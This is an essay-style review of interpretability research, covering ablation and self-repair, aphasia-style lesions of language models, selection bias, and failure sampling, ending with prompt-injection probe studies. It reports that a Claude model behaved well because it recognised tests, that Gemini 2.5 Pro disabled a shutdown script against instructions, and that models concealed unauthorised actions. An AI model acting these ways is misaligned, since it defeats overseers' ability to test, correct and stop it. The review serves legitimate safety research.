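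They found the same discrepancy in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing part of the motor cortex ruined the timing. One of these rats later had its motor cortex destroyed, and ten days after that it performed as well as before. It had no chance to practise in between, so relearning cannot explain the recovery.

Behaviour can also recover without the brain returning to its old state. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, a later songbird study, researchers permanently silenced many of HVC's inhibitory neurons. The birds' songs were disrupted for 30 to 90 days and then returned almost to their original form, but some HVC activity was still abnormal.

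In people, too, the two methods can give opposite results. Bell and Bultitude describe patients with permanent damage to the frontal eye fields, a region that helps control eye movements. These patients were worse at suppressing unwanted eye movements, but temporarily disrupting the same region with magnetic pulses made people better at it.

### Self-repair in language models

A language model cannot heal as a finch's brain does, because its weights stay fixed after training, but the rest of the model can still mask the loss of a part. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. When researchers ablate one head, later parts of the model often partly compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) report the same kind of compensation in *The Hydra Effect*, where they ablated whole attention layers.

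Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary training text. A head's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the correct token's logit, the score the model gives that token before turning scores into probabilities. If a head adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. They found this self-repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied widely from one token to the next. Sometimes the model did better without the head. They thought a single explanation was unlikely.

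Later research has explained much of this. A standard test sentence is "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". In GPT-2 Small, three attention heads are largely responsible for supplying the name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that the correct name's lead over the wrong one is 2.57 in the intact model and falls by only 0.28 when all three are removed, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the individual effects would predict. They also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from a useless component if researchers test components one at a time in the intact model. To find such backups, they compare each head's importance before and after removing the main heads.

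Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the backups are not responding to damage at all. They asked four models whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the verdict. Instead of simply deleting this signal, they turned it down in steps. A setting of λ = 1 is normal, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 substitutes the signal from the opposite statement. They then measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the verdict. A component that switched on only in an emergency would contribute the same amount until the signal fell below some level. What they found in 68 of the 81 was a straight line:

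contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component adds regardless of the signal, and γ is a fixed slope. In 52 of the 81 components, γ was negative, so they push against the verdict even in the undamaged model. Weakening the main signal weakens this push, which looks like repair from outside. The researchers had picked components whose outputs related to words for truth or falsity, so this proportion is not an estimate of how common such components are in general.

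These two accounts may be compatible. In the intact model λ is 1, so a component contributes own + γ. If these nearly cancel, the component looks useless until the main signal falls, which is how Gong and colleagues describe a dormant backup. Heavier damage may involve more than this. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) distinguishes two sources of self-repair in GPT-2 XL: some components contribute more to the answer, and others that normally suppress the answer do so less. With ten heads ablated, the first source accounted for 0.51 of the 0.97 logits recovered. With twenty or more ablated, it was at least twice as large as the second.

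Hu and colleagues compare self-repair with the songbird result to argue that the effect of an intervention reflects how the rest of the system reacts as well as what the part itself does. But silencing Nif made it look more important for song than it was, whereas self-repair makes an attention head look less important than it is. Waiting a few days helps with a finch but not with a model, because a model compensates within a single calculation. Ablating parts together works better for models. Bell and Bultitude describe a parallel in eye movements, where losing either of two areas causes a temporary deficit and losing both causes a lasting one.

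### Giving a language model aphasia

Several groups have applied lesion methods to language models by trying to reproduce aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) propose using stroke patients as an outside standard for judging which parts of a model matter for language. They took a model with 13 billion weights and 40 layers and added random noise to some of the weights in one layer at a time, instead of removing parts. They varied how many weights they changed and by how much. Then they gave the damaged model two tests that patients take, naming pictures and completing sentences, and sorted its mistakes into types, such as errors of meaning (saying "goat" for a sheep).

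The researchers first used patient data to build a statistical model that predicts damage in 24 brain regions from the mix of errors a person makes. Their database holds 410 patients, but only 214 had usable data for naming and 184 for sentence completion. They then entered the language model's errors into the statistical model to get a predicted brain lesion. Finally, they found the five patients whose errors were most similar to the language model's and checked whether those patients' real lesions resembled the prediction more than the lesions of five random patients did.

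| Test | Damaged versions of the model | Closer to matched patients than to random ones | Average gain in correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture naming | 1,987 | 67.1% | 0.013 |
| Sentence completion | 2,228 | 68.3% | 0.071 |

The percentages are well above the 50% expected by chance, but the average gains are small, and it is unclear whether we can learn much about the language model from the result. Every step after the first depends only on the mix of errors, so someone who typed in the same error percentages by hand would get the same predicted lesion and the same five patients. The test therefore mostly confirms that people who make similar errors tend to have similar lesions, which the statistical model already relied on. It could have failed if the language model's mistakes had been unlike any patient's, so it does show some resemblance in behaviour. Fridriksson and colleagues acknowledge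 that they have not shown a similar internal organisation. They suggest testing for it by starting from patients' errors and looking for the layers where damage reproduces them. Some of the researchers have a financial interest in companies that hold patents on the method.

Roll and colleagues compared symptoms directly and found less resemblance. They switched off varying fractions of the weights in seven types of component, layer by layer, in five models with about a billion weights each, which produced 2,528 different lesions. They then scored the damaged models' output and 6,000 responses from people with and without aphasia for the same symptoms. Every symptom they looked for appeared in the models, but the symptoms' frequencies and combinations differed greatly from those in human aphasia. They conclude that aphasia reflects the particular organisation of the human brain, and is not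 simply what happens when any language system breaks.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes lesions that produced a chosen kind of aphasia-like speech in 38 of 42 combinations of model, task and target. To find these lesions, the researchers ranked attention heads by how aphasic the model sounded without each one, removed heads in that order until a classifier recognised the target, and then put back any that weren't needed. The results show that such lesions exist, but they can't show what damage usually does to a model, because the search was designed to stop when it found aphasia. The heads involved in different types of aphasia also overlapped considerably, so the search did not find a separate part of the model for each type.

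### What ablation can do that a clinic cannot

Ablation gives interpretability researchers much more control than any neurologist has. They can remove any part of a model whose weights they have, including parts that no accident would destroy alone, whereas the layout of arteries can cause separate parts of the brain to fail together. Because every trial starts from the same model, researchers don't have to assume that their subjects are organised alike unless they want to draw conclusions about a different model. Roll and colleagues found similar patterns of symptoms across three families of small models, which is encouraging, but they detected no symptoms after ablating a single layer of a model with 7 billion weights.

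Researchers can also run controls that would be impossible with patients. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for sets whose removal did about as much damage as removing the three important heads in GPT-2 Small. Removing the 16 best matches did not reveal the backup heads, so the compensation depended on which heads were missing, not just on how badly the model performed. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar result for an image model, using disturbances of the same size as each ablation but unrelated to what the removed part had computed.

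An ablated model may still be a poor guide to how the intact model works. Removing a part can put the others into states that never occurred in training, much as silencing Nif put HVC into an unusual state. Roll and colleagues therefore treat their lesions as stress tests and do not infer a component's normal function directly from the symptoms. Turning a signal down within its usual range reduces this problem. Ahmad and colleagues did this, and the linear relationship they found held only within that range.

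Most of the failures that worry AI developers occur without a lesion. A successful jailbreak, for example, changes none of the model's weights. Such a failure can draw attention to a mechanism in the way Craik described, but researchers cannot find out what a part does by comparing a broken model with a working one, because they are the same model.

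## Does AI interpretability study mainly failures?

The best-known work in interpretability explained how models get small tasks right, though to explain a jailbreak, researchers have to examine what the model computed while it was failing.

### Small tasks with right answers

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) lists typical examples of these tasks. Bai and colleagues built an AI system that checks interpretability research by rerunning its code. To test it, they had AI agents replicate ten well-established results from the literature. In one task, the model has to supply "Mary" in the sentence about Mary and John. In others, it turns "Chief Executive Officer" into "CEO", completes "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a later year, or chooses a pronoun. The other six tasks are continuing a repeated sequence, avoiding unnecessary repetition, naming arguments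 in computer code, checking whether brackets balance, finding the largest number in a list, and modular addition.

None of these is a harmful failure. The pronoun task comes closest to a fault, because in its example the model calls a nurse "she". Bai and colleagues also used ten published projects by human researchers, one of which is about detecting hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). They added ten open questions of their own, including why models struggle to produce exactly the number of items requested. They chose all thirty to test their checker, so we can't assume the whole field has the same proportions. But someone who learned interpretability from its standard examples would see very few failures.

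Modular addition shows why such tasks are attractive. The network receives two numbers, a and b, and has to give the remainder after dividing their sum by p, which is like adding hours on a clock. Researchers found that a small network trained on this task treats each number as an angle. For a frequency w = 2πk/p, where k is a whole number, it works out the cosine and sine of wa and wb and combines them using a standard identity:

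cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

The network then scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct, and adds up the scores for several frequencies w. There are only p² possible questions, so researchers can check the explanation against all of them, which rules out sampling bias.

Nobody can do this for a language model, so researchers study these models one task at a time, according to *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). They usually start with a clearly defined behaviour, because its circuit (the set of connected parts that produces it) is easier to interpret than the mix of circuits behind a vague one. They then put together prompts that produce the behaviour and choose how to score the model's performance. So the prompts about Mary and John are in the sample because researchers expected them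 to produce the behaviour.

Research on grammar shows the same tendency. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 papers on syntactic knowledge in language models. They classed 140 as mechanistic, meaning studies of a model's internal workings. Most of the research across all 337 papers is on topics such as agreement, parts of speech and word order, which they call "relatively easy to get at" with existing tools, especially in English.

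Models also tend to do well on these topics. One standard test checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a correct sentence than to a slightly altered, incorrect one. Median accuracy was over 85% for every kind of agreement but below 75% for several topics where grammar depends on meaning, such as who "himself" can refer to. Researchers have studied topics that depend on meaning much less, so the literature is weighted towards things models can do. This doesn't prove that researchers avoided what models do badly, since a rule that is easy to test may also be easy to learn. The literature is also weighted towards one family of models, with BERT, an early language model from Google, and its variants accounting for 58% of the results.

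Graichen and colleagues sorted the mechanistic papers by method, stage of training, how large a part of the model they examined and whether the researchers intervened on it, but not by whether the model was succeeding or failing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers interpretability much more broadly, but groups work by method and by researchers' goals. Neither review reports what share of the field studies failures.

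### Looking where the light is

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) call the preference for easy tasks "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. Several of the paper's authors work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so this is criticism from inside the field. Researchers chose these tasks for their simplicity, and the resulting successes make interpretability look easier than it is. Attempts to explain circuits not selected for simplicity have gone less well.

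Researchers select again after the analysis, when they decide which explanations to publish. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) explains single responses with attribution graphs, diagrams of how features influenced one another on the way to the model's answer. The researchers found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, a figure that papers rarely report, and they acknowledged that the examples in the paper came from these successes. The mechanisms behind the other three quarters may be similar or quite different. The surgical records behind Penfield's map had the same kind of gap.

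*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, raises the same concern about "cherry-picked" achievements and calls for broader evaluation of methods. Bai and colleagues' replications show that even the standard tasks can produce a misleading success. The AI agent that studied the sentences about Mary and John reported strong support for its hypothesis, although its circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance, which is worse than random. On the acronym task, an agent had calculated a key score on only a subset of its examples, and a rerun gave 0.72 instead of 0.66, so the selection had made the result look worse than it was. These mistakes by AI agents are weak evidence about how often human researchers make similar ones, but the human-written projects also had reproducibility problems.

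### The turn towards safety problems

The evidence that interpretability researchers study failures is newer, and much of it comes from two companies. On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that over the previous year it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that complete understanding still seemed far out of reach, while partial understanding had already proved useful for safety.

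Nanda and colleagues also thought they had been measuring their progress badly. For much of 2024 the team worked on sparse autoencoders, small networks that produce dictionaries of features. It judged them mainly by how accurately they could rebuild activations from a few dictionary entries. The scores improved, but it was unclear how a better score would be useful. The team learned far more by trying the features on specific tasks, often with disappointing results. For example, it had predicted that a probe built from features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The team now recommends giving each project a "proxy task", a measurable problem on today's models that stands in for a real safety goal.

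*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) argues for testing methods on concrete problems, and its main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of the company's existing alignment tests because it had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted the activation pattern associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did not beat simple steering here, despite the effort the field had put into them. Nothing had visibly gone wrong in this case, and the researchers looked inside the model because its results were suspiciously good.

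Even so, a proxy task for safety usually starts with something a developer wants to prevent, so the new approach is likely to lead researchers to focus more on faults. It also gives them less reason to study ordinary behaviour for its own sake. Nanda and colleagues think most findings about how today's models work are not directly useful, because future models will be so different. They had earlier found that a model represents whether it knows facts about a person or thing. They value that work more as evidence that sparse autoencoders can turn up unexpected things than for what it revealed about hallucinations.

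Their advice to try the simplest method first narrows the sample further. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro learned while solving maths problems that it would be shut down before it could finish them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. The model's written reasoning suggested that this alarming behaviour was just confusion, because it could not both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. When the researchers told it that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied, so they did not examine its internals.

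That was a sensible way to save effort. But if other teams do the same, they will examine a model's internals mainly when its written output puzzles them, and those cases are unlikely to be typical.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. The interpretability team used to work mainly on a long-term attempt to break models down into understandable components and describe how these work together. Over the year before the update, it moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now focuses on monitoring models for misalignment they don't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic science on how models think and generalise.

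One reason is that a model's output and written reasoning may become a worse guide to what it is doing. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps. OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If problems no longer appear in the text, developers need to look for them in the activations.

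The other reason is a growing need to investigate incidents in which models misbehave. Claude and other systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and computer systems and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. To explain such an incident, investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, which Lindsey considers a natural question for interpretability. The team has recently put significant effort into these investigations, and a later section covers the findings.

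Anthropic still studies how its models work in general, as well as their failures. Its page about the team features research on emotion concepts and on a mental "workspace" for thoughts that do not appear in Claude's output. Monitoring should also involve ordinary conversations, because a monitor that hasn't been tested on them might raise many false alarms. The investigations are the part of the new programme that most resembles research on patients, since each one starts because something has gone wrong.

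### The case for basic research

Some researchers think the pragmatic approach will miss the discoveries that matter most. In a comment under Nanda and colleagues' announcement, one AI safety researcher argues that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. The commenter asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans they expected to work within ten years. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements, so anyone who thinks such improvements can reduce the risks from AI should generally favour them.

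Nanda and colleagues accept part of the criticism. They agree that some of the field should do research driven by curiosity, though they say their own team disagrees about how much. But they expect too many researchers to choose it anyway, because researchers find it the most appealing work. The interviewer Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda now considers the most ambitious vision of the field probably dead and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. Other researchers have not given up on that vision, and Barez and colleagues list the pursuit of complete understanding among six current orientations in the field.

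*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique of the DeepMind position, objects to how pragmatic research selects its methods. Looking inside a model takes more effort than reading its output, but researchers judge both approaches by the same results. Interpretability work survives if it beats the easier approach, and the work that does so may not be the work that explains the most about the model. This is a reasonable worry, but ambitious research had a similar problem, because for years the methods that attracted attention were the ones that worked on easy tasks.

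Choosing what to study out of curiosity doesn't guarantee a fair sample either. Nanda and colleagues say that Lindsey's team takes an interesting question or behaviour and explores it freely until it understands what is going on, and they consider the team unusually successful at this. But this approach leaves out behaviours that don't seem interesting, which make up much of what a language model does in a day.

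For the comparison with brain research, the disagreement matters most where researchers need to know what is normal to understand a fault. As with the five transcripts in which Claude switched languages, researchers cannot tell from cover-ups alone whether a feature related to concealment is also active when the model helps with a detective story. They would have to study the detective stories too, and Nanda and colleagues' criteria give them little reason to do so unless a safety problem already calls for the comparison.

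### Who can look inside which models

Outside researchers mostly work on models with published weights. For instance, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes work at the startup Goodfire that examined individual neurons in the open models Qwen3-32B and Kimi K3. Some outside researchers may eventually work inside AI labs. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it.

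Until then, nobody outside a company can check whether such findings hold for its unpublished designs, as the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. The post also asks which prompts and documents Goodfire drew its conclusions from, and suggests trying patterns that the model has to learn on the spot, gibberish, strings that trigger glitches, texts that training emphasized, and jailbreaks. These would make good stress tests, because an explanation is more convincing if it also predicts what happens in unfamiliar situations. But few people type such things into a chatbot, so a study that used all of them would still need a sample of ordinary conversations.

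Developers sometimes share a tool without sharing the model. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved method for reading concepts from a model's intermediate layers, developed in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They have released the code, but the public demonstration uses the open model Qwen3.6-27B instead of Claude. Outsiders can use the method to look for the same kinds of concepts in Qwen, but not to check what Anthropic reports about Claude.

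Cost also limits what developers examine. Nanda and colleagues started with Gemini's written reasoning in the shutdown experiment partly because methods that examine internals were expensive to apply to such a large model. A company has an obvious reason to take on that expense for an incident it has to explain to the public. Anthropic's own team carries out the investigations that Lindsey describes, so outsiders also depend on what the company decides to publish.

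The two biases therefore tend to affect different models. Researchers with an open model can choose a tidy task with a right answer, while a company tends to examine the incidents it has to explain. There are exceptions, since anyone can jailbreak an open model and record its activations, and Anthropic also studies how Claude does ordinary things such as planning a rhyme. But where the division holds, the biases do not cancel out. Researchers who knew how a small open model completes "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" and what Claude computed during a cyberattack would still know very little about what either model does when someone asks it to make an email to a landlord more polite. That request has no single right answer to score the email against, and no failure to prompt an investigation.

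## What can a sample of failures tell us, and what can it not?

Suppose investigators examine 100 failures of a model and find the same feature active in 90 of them. The feature is then a good candidate for a cause, and they can test it by switching it off and rerunning the failures. If even one failure reliably disappears, that shows the feature can matter, just as eight epilepsy patients were enough to show that concept cells exist. But the investigators still don't know how likely a failure is when the feature is active, because that depends mostly on how often it is active in runs where nothing went wrong, and they haven't examined any of those.

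### From failures to warnings

The investigators have estimated P(feature | failure), the probability that the feature is active given that the run fails. To use the feature as a warning, they need P(failure | feature), the probability that a run fails given that the feature is active. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(failure | feature) = P(feature | failure) × P(failure) / P(feature)

P(failure) is the base rate, and P(feature) is how often the feature is active across all runs. Suppose one run in 100,000 fails, and the feature is active in 90% of failures and 1% of other runs. Ten million runs would then contain 100 failures, with the feature active in 90. The feature would also be active in 99,999 of the 9,999,900 other runs. So only about 0.09% of the 100,089 runs with the feature active would be failures.

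The feature is still informative, because a run in which it is active is about 90 times as likely to fail as the average run. But failures are so rare that only about one in 1,100 runs with the feature active would fail. For half of all warnings to be correct at this base rate, the feature would have to be about 100,000 times as common in failures as in other runs. If it was active in 90% of failures, it could be active in only nine of every million successful runs.

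Examining more failures would make the 90% more precise but would leave the 1% and the base rate unknown. The base rate matters a lot. If 8% of runs failed, the same feature would be right 89% of the time. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict harmful behaviour, uses 8% to calculate how often an alarm would be correct. It takes this figure from the share of user requests that are malicious, and notes that this isn't the rate at which models misbehave. Even at 8%, every monitor it evaluated either missed too much harmful behaviour or raised too many false alarms for real use.

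When a disease is rare, even a good screening test can produce mostly false alarms. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) applies the same reasoning to predictions of violent crime. According to its review of earlier research, major studies of pretrial risk assessments typically report how well the tool ranks people by risk, but rarely how often a "high-risk" label is correct.

### Sampling by outcome

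Case-control studies are a standard way to study rare diseases without following millions of healthy people. Epidemiologists compare the histories of people who have the disease (the cases) with those of a sample of people who don't (the controls). King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, recommended the design to political scientists who study war. Their example dataset had 303,814 observations of pairs of countries, of which 1,042 were at war. By keeping all the wars and a small random sample of the observations without war, researchers could save about 99% of the variable cost of collecting new data and lose little precision.

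Investigators could do the same with 100 failures and 100 randomly chosen runs that went well:

| | Failures | Other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 90 | 1 |
| Feature inactive | 10 | 99 |

In this sample, 90 of the 91 runs with the feature active are failures, or 99%. That percentage depends on the investigators' decision to collect as many failures as other runs. If they had collected 1,000 other runs instead of 100, the feature would be active in ten of them, and 90 of the 100 active runs would be failures, or 90%. The true figure would be 0.09% in both cases.

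The odds ratio does not have this problem. The odds of something are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. The odds that the feature is active are 90/10 = 9 among failures and 1/99 among the other runs, so the odds ratio is 9 × 99 = 891. With 1,000 other runs, the second figure is 10/990, which equals 1/99, so the odds ratio is still 891. When failures are this rare, the odds ratio is also almost exactly the ratio of the risks, so a run with the feature active is about 890 times as likely to fail as one without it.

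Investigators can learn a lot from these 200 runs, but only about relative risk. The odds ratio would be 891 whether one run in a hundred failed or one in a billion. To calculate the absolute risk, they need the base rate from another source.

Logistic regression makes the missing piece easy to see. This method, which many probes use, predicts the logarithm of the odds of failure:

log odds = β₀ + β₁x

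Here x is 1 if the feature is active and 0 if it isn't. Fitted to the table above, β₁ is ln 891 ≈ 6.79, which is also correct for the whole population of runs. The intercept β₀ is ln(10/99) ≈ −2.29, which is much too high because half the sample consists of failures. King and Zeng give the standard correction, which is to subtract

ln[((1 − τ)/τ) × (ȳ/(1 − ȳ))]

from the intercept, where τ is the true share of failures and ȳ is their share in the sample. For a half-and-half sample and a base rate of one in 100,000, this is ln 99,999 ≈ 11.5. The log odds for a run with the feature active fall from 4.50 to −7.01. Converted to a probability, that is 0.09%, the same answer as Bayes' rule gives.

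The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of τ, which is hard to estimate when failures are rare. A random sample of 100,000 runs would contain one failure on average, and there is a 37% chance that it would contain none. King and Zeng's method also assumes that investigators have all the cases or a random sample of them, and that the controls are a random sample. If controls take effort to collect, they suggest collecting roughly two to five times as many controls as cases, because each further control adds less and less. If controls take no effort, they suggest collecting as many as possible. A developer that already computes the activations can collect controls with much less effort than someone who has to research the history of a pair of countries.

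### Causes that look like rivals

King and Zeng also warn researchers to take special precautions if they use such a sample to study how the explanatory variables relate to one another. Interpretability researchers with a collection of failures would naturally want to do this, for instance to find out which features tend to be active together, but their answer can be badly wrong even if every measurement is correct.

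A hypothetical model has only two causes of failure, A and B. Each occurs independently in 10% of runs, and either is enough to make a run fail. (These rates are unrealistically high, but they keep the numbers simple.) In 1,000 runs, A is present in 100, B in 100, and both in ten, so 190 runs fail. Of the 100 failures with B, ten (10%) also have A, whereas all 90 failures without B have A, because A is the only other cause.

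Leaving out the 810 runs that had neither cause makes A and B appear strongly opposed. Neither suppresses the other, but someone who saw only the failures would conclude that they are opposed and might look for a mechanism. The illusion is stronger when the causes are rarer. If each were present in one run in a thousand, A would appear in 0.1% of failures with B and still in 100% of those without B.

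*A critical appraisal of epidemiological studies comes from basic knowledge* calls this Berkson's bias, after a 1946 account of how hospital admission distorts the relation between diseases. *Healthcare utilization is a collider* gives the example of medical students who look for a link between gout and rheumatoid arthritis, which are assumed to be unrelated. Students who use 10,000 randomly selected charts find no link, but those who save time by using only rheumatology clinic patients find that gout seems to protect people from rheumatoid arthritis.

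The false relation can be positive as well as negative. Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*, explain that its direction depends on how the two factors combine to bring a case into the sample. If A and B each multiply the risk of failure by ten, and both together multiply it by 100, they look unrelated among failures. If both together multiply it by 1,000, they look positively related, and if by only 20, negatively related. To correct for the bias, investigators would need to know how A and B combine, which is often what they are trying to find out.

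Griffith and colleagues also describe how unstable a result from selected data can be. Among users of a British app for tracking COVID-19 symptoms, people who took ACE inhibitors, a type of blood pressure drug, were twice as likely to report symptoms that suggested an infection. In an earlier, smaller version of the data, the odds ratio had been above four. Among users who had been tested for the virus, the drugs looked mildly protective, although the evidence for any association was weak. The researchers who analysed the app's data found that selection alone could explain the original result, since people on these drugs and people with symptoms may both have been more likely to use the app.

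A collection of AI incident reports is like a collection of death certificates. *Collider and reporting biases involved in the analyses of cause of death* points out that death certificates contain nothing about the living, so studying them alone can strengthen or reverse the apparent association between two causes of death. Incident reports, however carefully investigators write them, likewise contain nothing about the cases where no incident occurred.

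Neuropsychologists can run into this too. If a clinic sees only people with a memory problem, a speech problem or both, the two problems will be negatively correlated among its patients even if they are unrelated in the population. The argument from H.M. and K.F. avoids this because it needs only to show that each ability can fail without the other, regardless of how often that happens.

Unlike a clinic, researchers with a model's weights can turn A up in a run that was going well and see whether B falls. If B doesn't change, they have good reason to think that the opposition came from the sample. They can also count how often A and B occur together in ordinary operation, which requires no intervention.

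### The failures nobody notices

In practice, investigators have the failures that somebody noticed, rather than the full set or random sample assumed so far. King and Zeng describe a study that compares all the liver cancer patients in a local hospital with a random sample of Americans who don't have the disease. Besides having cancer, the patients differ from the others in having sought care, found the right specialist and had the right tests. A researcher could easily mistake a habit of seeing doctors for a cause of liver cancer.

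The odds ratio does not survive this kind of selection. If failures are more likely to be noticed when the feature is active, the ratio that investigators observe is

observed odds ratio = true odds ratio × (share noticed when active / share noticed when inactive)

Suppose the feature is active in only half of all failures and 1% of other runs, so the true odds ratio is 99. If people notice failures nine times as often when the feature is active, it will be active in 90% of the noticed failures, and the observed odds ratio will be 891. The original example has the same figures, so investigators who had only the noticed failures and the controls couldn't tell which of the two situations they were in.

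The opposite error is more worrying. A feature related to concealment might be active in 90% of failures, but if the model conceals those failures well, people might notice them only a tenth as often as the rest. The feature would then be active in 47% of noticed failures, and its odds ratio would fall from 891 to 89. The better a model hides a kind of failure, the more a sample of known failures will understate how strongly the features involved are associated with failure.

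A sample of reported failures also leaves out near misses. If an agent tries to delete the wrong files but lacks permission, there may be no damage and no report. The model's internals could be almost the same as in a run that became an incident. Investigators who never see these runs will find it harder to separate what made the model attempt the action from what allowed the action to succeed.

King and Zeng suggest choosing controls from people who had the same liver test and turned out to be healthy. The AI equivalent would be runs that triggered the same review as the failures but proved harmless. Choosing controls this way removes much of the difference in how the two groups entered the study, but the conclusions then apply only to runs that would trigger a review.

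Searching everyday traffic with an automatic detector finds some of the unreported failures, but it also flags runs that went well. If investigators used the feature from the first example as their detector and accepted everything it flagged, more than 99.9% of the runs they counted as failures would have gone well. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) calls this silent contamination and measures it in a real dataset whose true labels the researchers could recover. Investigators could remove the false alarms by checking each flagged run by hand, but they would have to check about 100,000 false alarms for every 90 real failures.

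Uneven attention also limits what better statistics can achieve. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* argues that watching some groups more closely than others can lower the best precision any classifier could reach from the same information. The argument is about policing, but developers also watch some uses of a model more closely than others.

### Probes on ordinary inputs

These problems are easy to find in probes built to detect trouble from a model's activations. Some probes, for example, look for prompt injection, in which someone plants text in an email, file or web page to make an AI agent that reads it follow instructions its user never gave. A probe can screen everything the agent reads with almost no extra compute and send suspicious cases to a slower, more reliable check.

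*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) tested such probes on six open models in simulated applications for banking, office work, messaging and travel. In the usual method, all the training data comes from runs that contain an attack. The positive examples are the moments just after the agent has read the planted text. The negative examples are the other moments in the same runs, which is much like recruiting controls from inside the hospital.

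Researchers usually score the result by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The standard probes scored between 0.97 and 1.00, but a simple classifier with no access to the model's activations scored between 0.91 and 0.98. It used only seven numbers, which described the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts. A probe could therefore score very well on this test without detecting the attack.

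Kale and Vishwanath then made fairer comparisons. For each attack, they took a "clean twin", the same moment in the same task without the planted text. They also made a harmless look-alike, which put an innocent notice in the attack's formatting, and a version with a harmless instruction to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. They trained a new classifier with clean twins and look-alikes among its negative examples. To separate the effect of the data from that of the classifier, they also trained the same kind of classifier on the standard data. The table gives the median share of cases that each classifier flagged across the six models, in applications seen during training and at the default threshold of 0.5.

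| | Standard probe | New classifier, standard data | New classifier, matched negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 80% | 59% | 17% |
| Harmless look-alikes | 98% | 95% | 11% |
| Harmless instructions | 90% | 81% | 33% |
| Attacks in plain text | 98% | 97% | 96% |

Most of the improvement came from the data, and detection barely fell here. None of the probes had been trained on the harmless instructions, so the fall from 90% to 33% also shows some benefit beyond the cases in their training data.

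It mattered which ordinary examples the researchers added. In a separate comparison, adding clean twins alone reduced false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of clean moments from other points in the conversation reduced them only to 45%. Twins mostly removed the shortcut based on position, and look-alikes mostly removed the one based on formatting, so removing both shortcuts required both kinds of example.

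The improvement was less complete in applications that the probes had not been trained on. The new probe still flagged only 6% of clean twins and 10% of look-alikes, but it caught 58% of plain-text attacks, compared with 95% for the standard probe. The results also depend on the threshold. When Kale and Vishwanath set each threshold to flag 1% of the new application's own normal traffic, the standard probe caught a median 87% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the new one caught 74%. Most clean twins score below such a strict threshold, so this test does not reveal the shortcut. A probe can therefore be useful for detecting attacks but misleading about what the model represents, which is what interpretability researchers usually want to know.

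The intercept correction helps explain why the default threshold is a poor choice. Kale and Vishwanath gave the positive and negative classes equal total weight when they trained the new classifier. If its negatives were a random sample of traffic, an item scoring 0.5 would have an even chance of containing an attack only if half of everything the agent read contained one. If 1% did, the correction would be ln 99 ≈ 4.6, and an item with the same score would have a 1% chance. The negatives were not a random sample, so the corrected figure would still be rough. In their simulation with a 1% attack rate, the standard probe at its default threshold sent about 315,000 of every million items to the slower check, and the new classifier sent 74,000.

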